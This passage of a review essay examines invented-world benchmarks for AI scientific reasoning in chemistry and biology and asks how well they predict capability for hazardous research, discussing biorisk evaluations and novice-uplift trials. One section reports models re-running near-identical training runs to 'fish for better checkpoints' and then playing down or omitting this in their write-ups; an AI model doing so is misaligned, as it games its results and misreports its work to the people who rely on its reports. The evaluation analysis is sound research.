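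LUCA's prediction tasks also focus on a situation that may be uncommon in real cells. Gogleva and colleagues chose gene pairs whose joint effect an additive rule always gets wrong. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) studied cells in which experimenters had activated pairs of real genes. Adding the two genes' separate effects predicted the outcome better than any of the seven deep-learning models they tested. Of 124,000 possible interactions, they detected only 5,035, or about 4%. They measured gene activity on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied effects into sums, so the figure is not directly comparable with LUCA's traits. But a program that does badly in LUCA because it adds effects might do quite well on real cells.

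The organisms are simpler than cells in other ways. They always settle into a steady state, so they lack the rhythms and switches found in living cells. Each has exactly one fault, and a single intervention can always correct at least one abnormal trait. Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that models would fail as often in real biology. They also tested no people, so nobody knows whether a biologist with 31 experiments would diagnose more organisms than Opus did.

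## Nonstandard chemistry and laboratories on a fictional planet

The organisms in LUCA have genes, but no molecules react inside them. *LLM-AutoSciLab*, which also covers altered physical laws and gene networks, introduced a chemistry test called ActiveSciBench-Chem with 57 simulated reactions, each sped up by an enzyme. The model chooses the conditions, measures the reaction's initial speed, and tries to recover the rate law, the formula for that speed.

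### The Michaelis–Menten law and one change to it

An enzyme binds a molecule called the substrate, turns it into product and releases it. When substrate is plentiful, nearly every enzyme molecule is busy, so adding more substrate hardly speeds up the reaction. The Michaelis–Menten law describes this levelling off:

v = VS / (K + S)

where v is the rate, S is the concentration of substrate, V is the maximum rate and K is the concentration that gives half the maximum. If V is 100 and K is 5, a concentration of 5 gives a rate of 50, and a concentration of 20 gives 80.

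Some enzymes slow down when there is too much substrate, because a second substrate molecule binds and blocks them. This adds a term to the law:

v = VS / (K + S + S²/L)

where L sets how much substrate it takes to block the enzyme. The table uses L = 500. Its last column shows a plain Michaelis–Menten law fitted to the blocked enzyme's rates at concentrations 5 and 20.

| Substrate | Plain law | Law with blocking | Plain law fitted to two points |
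|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| 500 | 99.0 | 49.8 | 94.4 |

A model that measured only at 5 and 20 would find that the plain law fits perfectly, with V = 95.2 and K = 4.57. At 500 this law predicts 94.4, but the true rate is 49.8, so a single measurement there rules it out.

In ActiveSciBench-Chem the model sets seven inputs: the concentrations of the substrate, a second substrate, an inhibitor and the product, plus the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. Only some matter in any one task, and the model has to find out which. It may also have to vary two inputs together to tell how they interact. For example, one inhibitor might triple K by competing for the enzyme's binding site, while another halves V by binding elsewhere. Under the plain law above, both cut the rate from 50 to 25 at a substrate concentration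 of 5, but at 500 the first leaves a rate of 97.1 and the second 49.5.

### Results by tier

The easy tasks use standard textbook laws. Medium tasks combine them, for example by adding an inhibitor and a temperature effect to the Michaelis–Menten law. Hard tasks use nonstandard mechanisms, such as activation by metal ions or a product that speeds up its own formation. Real enzymes show most of these mechanisms, so a model may already know many of the candidate laws, as in *DiscoverPhysics*.

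The researchers compared their system with several simpler methods. In the full system, a small model generates many candidate rate laws and GPT-4o-mini reviews them. The system then runs experiments where the candidates' predictions differ most, which in the example above would mean a concentration near 500. PySR, the formula-fitting program from the physics tests, refines the candidates. The closest competing method, Bayesian experimental design, also chooses experiments where predictions differ, but its candidate laws come from a fixed, handwritten list. The table shows the percentage of laws whose form each method recovered, regardless of the values of the constants.

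| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with or without code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation with PySR | 22.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| PySR on a fixed set of experiments | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Bayesian experimental design | 77.8 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Full system | 55.6 | 22.2 | 42.9 | 35.1 |

The full system's advantage on hard tasks is uncertain because the methods were apparently tested on different numbers of them. The full system's percentages are consistent with 57 tasks, 21 of them hard, while those for PySR and Bayesian experimental design are consistent with only 38 tasks, three of them hard. On the easy and medium tasks combined, Bayesian experimental design, the closest competitor, recovered 12 of 35 laws and the full system recovered 11 of 36, so the full system's overall lead comes entirely from the hard tasks.

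GPT-4o-mini on its own tended to submit generic textbook laws without testing which inputs mattered. This resembles the return to familiar formulas in the physics tests. But the model also failed every easy task, where the right answer was a textbook law, so reliance on memory cannot fully explain its failures. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the other three main models tested were all from the Qwen3 family. Current leading models would probably do better.

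The nonstandard tasks do not seem to have been harder because they were nonstandard. The full system recovered nine of the 21 hard laws and six of the 27 medium ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining several familiar effects may be at least as difficult as adding one unfamiliar effect. But the researchers did not compare standard and nonstandard laws with the same number of inputs and constants, so they cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of complexity. They also describe the tiers inconsistently, giving blocking by excess substrate as an example of a medium task in one place and as a standard family in another.

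### Choosing between known mechanisms

Newer models have taken a related test that does not require them to invent the law. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave ten models a list of 20 mechanisms by which a catalyst might turn a substrate into a product. Each of 200 simulated systems followed one of the 20. The model had five rounds to choose starting concentrations of substrate, product and catalyst. After each round, a program fitted all 20 mechanisms to the accumulated data and reported how well each fitted.

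A run counted as a success if the true mechanism fitted best at the end. The program did the fitting, so the score measures how informative the model's experiments were. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat both a fixed set of well-spread experiments and a standard optimisation method. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 only matched the fixed set. A program that simulated each mechanism before choosing an experiment did better than any of the models.

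Two language models graded the written reasoning. Nearly all the tested models kept track of which mechanisms still fitted the evidence, but they differed much more in how well they designed experiments and predicted results. In one system, some of the remaining mechanisms required the catalyst to be activated first, while another required it to pick up an extra substrate molecule. One model proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, which should slow it only if the extra molecule is required. A lower-scoring response recognised the relevant differences between the mechanisms but proposed adding product, which had little to do with those differences.

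This fits what Gogleva and colleagues found in LUCA, where models did much worse when they had to work out what each possible fault predicted. But when Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to make such predictions, the grades for prediction rose for all nine, while success rates did not clearly change. Some of the new predictions may have sounded better without leading to better experiments.

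### Why chemistry is hard to change consistently

None of these tests changes the elements. Tests with an altered periodic table, invented elements or new bonding rules appear to be rare, probably because chemical facts depend so heavily on one another.

Suppose a tester declares that carbon forms three bonds instead of four. Methane changes from CH₄ to CH₃, and ethane from C₂H₆ to C₂H₄. Carbon dioxide is no longer possible, since its carbon has four bonds, so the simplest oxide might be C₂O₃. The equation for burning methane changes from

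CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

to

2CH₃ + 3O₂ → C₂O₃ + 3H₂O

So far this requires only bookkeeping. To ask how much heat the flame gives off, the tester needs the strengths of the new bonds. To ask whether the oxide is a gas or makes water acidic, the tester needs further facts that no experiment can supply.

Calculating those facts from quantum mechanics does not solve the problem. Carbon forms four bonds because it has four electrons in its outer shell. If the tester keeps those electrons, the calculation still gives four bonds. If the tester removes one, along with a proton, the result is boron, which usually forms three bonds. The question is then about boron under another name, and a model can answer it from recall.

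A deeper change to chemistry can be consistent, at least for simple questions. In real atoms, each orbital holds two electrons. The first shell has one orbital to fill, and the next two each have four before an inert element appears. The first inert elements are therefore numbers 2, 10 and 18, which are helium, neon and argon. If each orbital held three electrons and the filling order stayed the same, they would be numbers 3, 15 and 27, the elements we know as lithium, phosphorus and cobalt. This question has a definite answer, but a model can reach it by counting. To ask about boiling points or poisons in the same world, the tester would have to recalculate the properties of every substance involved, with no measurements to check them against.

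A force law is much easier to change in isolation. When Zheng and colleagues changed the exponent in the law of gravity, they had to adjust the units of the constant, but their simulator only had to return forces and motions. Rate laws are also easy to change, since real enzymes already follow many different ones and a new one need not contradict anything. But a catalyst cannot shift a reaction's equilibrium, so if the rate law includes the reverse reaction, its constants must agree with the equilibrium reached without the catalyst.

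*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) goes further by generating equations at random. Four of its 80 simulated worlds are labelled as chemical kinetics, and some of the substances in them may be hidden from the model. The program draws a random network of influences and builds each equation from a stock of mathematical terms. It discards any world that matches one of 300 named laws, though only about one in 20,000 candidates from the kinetics and mechanics generators matches. The same method also produces mechanics worlds, so the "chemistry" seems to be mostly in the labels.

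GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. These totals cover 20 subjects, so they are a weak measure of performance in chemistry. In 55% of the failed runs, the model had collected enough data for a fitting program to succeed when given the correct form of the equations. Hidden quantities explained only part of the difficulty. When Ji and colleagues let four models measure every hidden quantity in 18 worlds, the number of successful runs rose from 8 to 17 out of 72.

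### A laboratory on Planet X

Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DISCOVERYWORLD*, avoided the consistency problem by inventing the place and keeping the science mostly familiar. They describe their tasks, many set on a fictional Planet X, as "realistic (but simplified) rather than counterfactual", so background knowledge still helps. An agent moves around a simulated world, picks up objects, uses instruments and runs experiments. The 120 tasks cover eight themes at three levels of difficulty, with five versions at each level.

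In the chemistry theme, the agent mixes chemicals to make a rust remover, and the rust decreases as the mixture gets closer to the right one. In the plant theme, it has to discover which combinations of nutrients make seeds grow. In the reactor theme, it measures crystals to find what determines their resonant frequency. In one version, the frequency is 96 times the density reading plus 102. The agent can work out this formula from two crystals with readings of 5 and 8, which have frequencies of 582 and 870. It can then set the reactor to 1,062 for a crystal with a reading of 10.

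Each task has three scores. The completion score depends on whether the agent achieved the goal, and the procedural score gives credit for useful steps, such as measuring every crystal. The knowledge score depends on whether the agent stated the explanation, such as the formula for the frequency. Jansen and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o and recruited 11 scientists with a master's degree or doctorate. The table shows completion and knowledge scores, in that order, as percentages for the scientists and two of the agents: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Hypothesizer, which also keeps a record of its hypotheses.

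| Task | Scientists | ReAct | Hypothesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, normal | 90 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 40 |
| Chemistry, challenge | 89 / 77 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Plants, normal | 100 / 64 | 60 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Plants, challenge | 70 / 32 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| All normal and challenge tasks | 66 / 55 | 18 / 12 | 15 / 14 |

Each agent attempted each task in only five versions, so 40% means two successes. ReAct scored between 82% and 91% for useful steps on these four tasks, even on those it never completed. Some failures had little to do with science. On ten sets of simple exercises, such as going through doors or picking up an object, ReAct succeeded 60% of the time, and it reached a named room in only one attempt out of five.

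The latest scores cover only parts of the benchmark. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3-Flash on 16 easy tasks from all eight themes. A ReAct agent completed 43.8% of them. A more elaborate system, which had practised on other versions of the same themes and saved the rules it confirmed, completed 93.8%. The practice probably made the tasks a weaker test of discovery, because the system could learn beforehand how each theme worked.

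*EvoBelief* (2026) used GPT-5.4 on new versions of the reactor and plant tasks. Its system forms rival rules, tests them and relies on a rule only after that rule has correctly predicted a new result. The table compares this system with a ReAct agent using the same model, with percentages for the normal level first and the challenge level second.

| | ReAct | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, completion | 0.0 / 0.0 | 83.3 / 58.3 |
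| Reactor, knowledge | 0.0 / 0.0 | 79.2 / 62.5 |
| Plants, completion | 41.7 / 50.0 | 75.0 / 83.3 |
| Plants, knowledge | 16.7 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 33.3 |

The full system completed more of the reactor tasks than the scientists did in 2024, when they completed 60% at the normal level and 33% at the challenge level. Both agents used GPT-5.4, so the improvement came from the procedure built around the model. That procedure includes fitting formulas to measurements, so it supplies part of the skill the task was meant to test, much as running code did the counting in the letter puzzles.

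On the challenge version of the plant tasks, two other methods completed 75% of the tasks but earned no credit for knowledge. For example, a plant might need either of two nutrients but not both. An agent that finds the first nutrient works alone can grow the plants without testing the second, or the two together.

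## Whether invented worlds measure what hazardous research requires

Someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen or chemical has to decide which parts of a large literature apply, find out why a procedure failed, and handle delicate materials without ruining them. Each attempt may take days. The table compares these demands with what a fictional-world task usually requires of a model.

| Demand | In a fictional-world task | In a real laboratory |
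|---|---|---|
| Choosing relevant knowledge | The tester supplies the facts or makes stored ones useless | The literature is huge and partly wrong |
| Working out what a hypothesis predicts | Often the main difficulty | Just as necessary |
| Troubleshooting | Usually one fault, and every intervention works | Several faults at once, perhaps including the experimenter's mistakes |
| Hands-on skill | None | Often decides the result |
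| Messy materials | Random noise added to a number | Contaminated cells, impure chemicals, faulty instruments |
| Slow and costly experiments | A limit on the number of measurements | Days of waiting, and supplies that run out |

Troubleshooting looks similar in both settings, but the logic differs. When a model blocks a gene in LUCA, the gene always stops working. Suppose a biologist is 80% confident that a certain gene controls a trait, and the method for blocking genes works 70% of the time. The biologist tries to block the gene and the trait doesn't change. In LUCA this would refute the hypothesis, apart from a little noise. In the laboratory the block may have failed, so the biologist's confidence should fall only to

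(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.24/0.44 = 55%

A real experimenter is therefore sometimes right to doubt an inconvenient result. Fictional tasks give a model little practice at judging when.

### Assessments built on real biology

Developers who assess biological risk mostly use questions about real organisms. One of the best-known tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the solver must pick out all the true ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten, so guessing succeeds much less often than on the four-option exam on the Glianorex. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists,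 even in the experts' own specialities.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, describes the test as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Beam took only the text questions, because 172 of the 279 questions require images. A related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

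The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses both tests, along with ProtocolQA, which is built from published laboratory protocols with steps changed or deleted. The model reads about a hypothetical bad outcome and has to say which step needs correcting. Unlike in a counterfactual task, memory helps here, because a model that remembers the original protocol can spot what is missing.

None of these is a fictional-world task. The nearest example in a developer's assessment seems to be the "black-box RNA sequence design task" that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. MCNAIR mentions it in an outside review of Anthropic's judgments. In a black-box task, a model receives scores for its attempts but not the scoring method, much as in an invented-system task. But RNA is a real molecule, so knowledge of real biology could still help. Government institutes also test models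 for biological and chemical risks, but they usually publish little about the questions, so one of them could be using an invented organism without outsiders knowing.

Whether a fictional-world task would be useful depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, distinguishes two levels of capability. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and at CB-2, it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Known weapons have a literature, so recall could supply much of what CB-1 requires. Designing a new weapon requires reasoning about results that nobody has published, which is closer to what fictional tasks test.

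Anthropic places its recent models at CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has become less confident in doing so. In June 2026 it called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reports that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Because the judgment is so close, a test that separates reasoning from recall could be a useful addition.

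### From test answers to laboratory results

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on the work the test represents. No one appears to have measured the predictive validity of fictional tasks for hazardous research. But researchers have compared performance on computer-based biology questions with performance in a laboratory, and the results differ.

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They worked on eight biology benchmarks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Access to the models made participants 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts, who had the internet but no language models. The novices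 with models did better than the experts on three of these four.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. Half the participants could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

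| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. There were also signs of a modest benefit from language models. The group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though the results were also consistent with no improvement.

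Some of the obstacles came from the models' advice, which often recommended the wrong sequences and materials on a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. Other obstacles were practical, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it showed them how to do the physical work. A test in which the model types "block G012" cannot measure how well it teaches someone to keep cells alive.

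The trial also measured people using models, whereas the fictional tasks in earlier sections measured models alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outperformed the novices using them. A strong model might therefore help less than its score suggests, at least until people learn to use it well or it can direct laboratory equipment itself. Both studies used models from 2025, and Anthropic's CB-1 judgments suggest that current models would help novices more.

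A test of real virology can thus overstate what a novice with a model will achieve in a laboratory. A test on an invented organism is even further removed from laboratory work, so its scores need to be checked against real work before anyone uses them as a forecast. The check has to cover the specific task, because in SciLaws-Bench a model's result in one invented world barely predicted its result on the matching real problem.

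### Ignored evidence in real chemistry

The best evidence that fictional tasks reveal something about real science comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains, most of them in chemistry and materials science. In one domain, the agent has to identify metals dissolved in a limited sample of water by adding reagents and watching for colour changes and solids. A program calculates the results from real thermodynamic data. In another, the agent operates a real atomic force microscope.

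Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on the 25 runs checked. In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it proposed a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief because of contrary evidence.

These habits resemble those in LUCA, where models often saw evidence against their diagnosis and kept it anyway. One of the eight domains is itself an invented-system task. The agent measures the resistance between points in a hidden circuit and has to work out how the resistors are connected, which takes logic but almost no scientific knowledge. Ríos-García and colleagues found much the same pattern of reasoning across all their domains, so unfamiliar names or invented rules do not seem to cause these habits.

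Other researchers have seen it in agents doing real research. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a research agent that planned its own work always followed a hypothesis with a test, but never explicitly updated a belief based on the evidence. *Agon* (2026) describes an autonomous research system that, in one case, reported that a robot-style controller was learning because its training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, even though the controller's success rate was still zero.

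But the percentages don't show that ignoring evidence makes agents fail. Agents ignored it most often, in 82% of runs, on routine procedures such as running a molecular simulation, where they performed best. They ignored it in 60% of runs on tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they did worse. Many results in a routine procedure need no response. The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, so it doesn't mean that agents held on to refuted beliefs in the other 74%.

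Ríos-García and colleagues also wrote separate questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical analysis explained, and the software around the model for only 1.5%. This supports testing reasoning separately. But the reasoning questions were about the inferences each domain required, so they still involved chemistry, and with only three models, one strong model can dominate the result. Two of the three also lacked the knowledge needed to plan chemical syntheses or to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

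The agents were also unreliable. On two of the chemistry domains, their chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts fell below 5%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has about the same chance of succeeding six times in a row (0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%). A long project in which failed steps can't be repeated needs a similar run of successes, while most fictional-world tests report an average over separate attempts.

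### Choosing the facts to reason from

Fictional tasks either give the model the facts it needs or make it discover them by experiment. In real science, a model has to pick the relevant facts from everything it has stored. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this step holds small models back. The team assembled SciReas, a collection of science questions from ten existing benchmarks, and developed KRUX, a method for separating knowledge from reasoning.

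In KRUX, a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, first works through a question. The researchers extract general facts from its working, such as a definition or a mechanism, and leave out anything specific to the question or its answer. A weaker model then gets the same question along with these facts. The table shows the results for two small models on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. The reasoning training consisted of worked solutions in mathematics and science.

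| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3 | 28.1 |
| With reasoning training | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| With R1's facts | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| With both | 54.5 | 54.7 |

The facts helped both models more than the training did. For Llama, the facts alone added 15.4 points and the training alone added 11.3. Together they added 26.6, nearly the sum of the two separate gains. Because the gains hardly overlapped, a test of only one would have missed much of what limited the model. On LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology and appears in several hazard assessments, the facts added 9 points to Qwen's score and the training added only 1.5.

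This is the strongest evidence against relying on fictional tasks, because they remove the step on which these models most needed help. But calling that step "knowledge" is a little misleading, because DeepSeek-R1 had to reason well to find out which facts mattered, and a list of them narrows the search for an answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and tested it with models trained only on mathematics. On another set of science questions, the original Qwen scored 59.0% when given facts from its own working and 63.7% when given facts from the mathematics-trained Qwen's working. Yet the two models did about equally well when the researchers tested them directly on such facts, so the original model had the facts but did not bring up the right ones.

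A fictional task could include this step if the tester supplied a long textbook about an invented organism instead of a short list of facts, much as SynthWorlds makes models search a collection of renamed articles. But searching a supplied text is easier to observe than recalling facts from memory, and probably isn't quite the same skill. The models in KRUX are also very small. Current leading models store far more knowledge and may be better at retrieving it.

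### A misleading measure of knowledge

In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) make a stronger claim about knowledge. They wrote 144 pairs of science problems in which both problems require the same steps but different facts. One pair involves finding the pressure of a gas and the acidity of a solution. Both problems require recalling a formula, substituting the numbers and calculating. The researchers compared reasoning and standard versions of five models or pairs of related models, and counted a gain whenever the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version missed.

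They found that at least one member of the pair improved in 69 cases, and that only one improved in 63 of these (91.3%). They argue that better reasoning should help with both members, since the steps are the same. They conclude that 91.3% of the gains depend on knowledge.

To interpret that figure, we need to know what it would be if a gain on one problem had nothing to do with a gain on its partner. The five comparisons on 144 pairs make 720 cases. There were 47 gains on the first member of a pair and 28 on the second. If they were independent, the expected number of cases with both would be

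720 × (47/720) × (28/720) = 1.83

That leaves 45.17 gains on the first member alone and 26.17 on the second alone, or 71.34 together. The share of one-sided cases would then be 71.34/73.17, about 97.5%. The observed share is lower because gains on both members occurred six times, more than three times as often as independence predicts. This is a slight sign that some of the improvement was shared, but four of the six came from one comparison between two separately trained models.

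The measure is high mainly because gains were rare. It also counts a gain as dependent on knowledge if the standard model had already solved the partner problem and so left no room for improvement. Abdaljalil and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because one-sided gains can come from better reasoning.

Some of the gains may be due to chance, since two of the models lost about as many problems as they gained. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed before and missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. IsoSci therefore adds little evidence that knowledge is the bottleneck, and KRUX remains much better evidence for it.

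### Research that no model has read

A tester can use real research that a model has not seen instead of inventing a world. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The target was a recent method for training language models, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper on this method, each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one.

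After adjustment for the extra time it took, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described this in its working as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups played down or omitted the repetitions. The models had plenty of evidence and misreported it, and a test that marks only a final formula or diagnosis would not detect this.

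This design includes most of what fictional tasks leave out. The model has to choose from everything it knows about the field, deal with noisy results and spend a costly budget wisely. Epoch AI could also observe models that knew the method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper, still fell short of its results, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too, so the original failure cannot have been due entirely to difficulty inventing the method.

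*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with a related design. Agents spent six days on the central question of a paper not yet published, and the paper's authors judged the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Models also fell short on ordinary office work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

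Tests based on unpublished discoveries are expensive and can be used only for a short time. Epoch AI's results so far come from a single paper, and new models had learned its contents before the researchers finished writing up. LUCA can generate a new organism on demand, but nobody can produce a new discovery that way. A worse problem for hazardous biology is that the closest match would be unpublished work on dangerous pathogens, which assessors should not spread or ask a model to reproduce. They could use unpublished research on harmless organisms instead, but each trial would take weeks in a laboratory, and they would still have to argue that the skills carry over to hazardous research.

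### Four combinations of scores

Reasoning and knowledge each limit performance, so an assessor learns more from using both a fictional-world task and a knowledge test than from using either alone. The table shows what an assessor can infer about a model from the two results together.

| | Strong domain knowledge | Weak domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| High fictional score | It has two of the main ingredients. Test it on realistic projects and with people in a laboratory. | Its ignorance is weak protection. Test it again with papers and a search tool. |
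| Low fictional score | It may still give dangerous help with known methods. It may be less able to develop new ones. | This is the most reassuring result, but only for the tools, prompts and users that the assessor tried. |

Suppose a model can solve a laboratory problem either by recalling the solution or by working it out from supplied facts, and that its chances of doing each are independent. One model recalls 80% of solutions and can work out 10% of the rest. Another recalls 10% and can work out 70% of the rest.

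| | Remembers | Works out | Solves overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 10% | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Second model | 10% | 70% | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 73% |

The first model would score about 10% on a fictional task, and the second would score about 10% on a knowledge test. Each test would make one model look harmless, although both solve most of the problems.

The first model shows why a low score in a fictional world cannot establish safety. Someone following a published method may need no original reasoning from the model, only the relevant passage from the literature and advice on common failures. The test may also cause the low score, for example by giving the model too few observations or no room to write out its working. Adding a procedure for testing rules greatly improved GPT-5.4's results in DISCOVERYWORLD. A determined user could add a similar procedure, and a trained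 scientist could do the reasoning and ask the model only for facts.

A high score on fictional tasks matters most for the second model, whose developer may call it safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge. A model that can learn an unfamiliar system from a few pages may also learn dangerous material from pages a user supplies. Even the small models in KRUX gained 12 to 15 points on GPQA when given the relevant facts.

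A model's ignorance is a better safeguard when the knowledge it lacks is unwritten laboratory experience. Even written knowledge may not be enough, since Fable 5 could not match the human training method when given the paper. An assessor can measure part of this protection by giving the model the Virology Capabilities Test twice, once from memory and once with a library of papers. If the score rises a lot with the library, the model's ignorance gave little protection. A small rise would be more reassuring, provided that the library contained the information the questions required.
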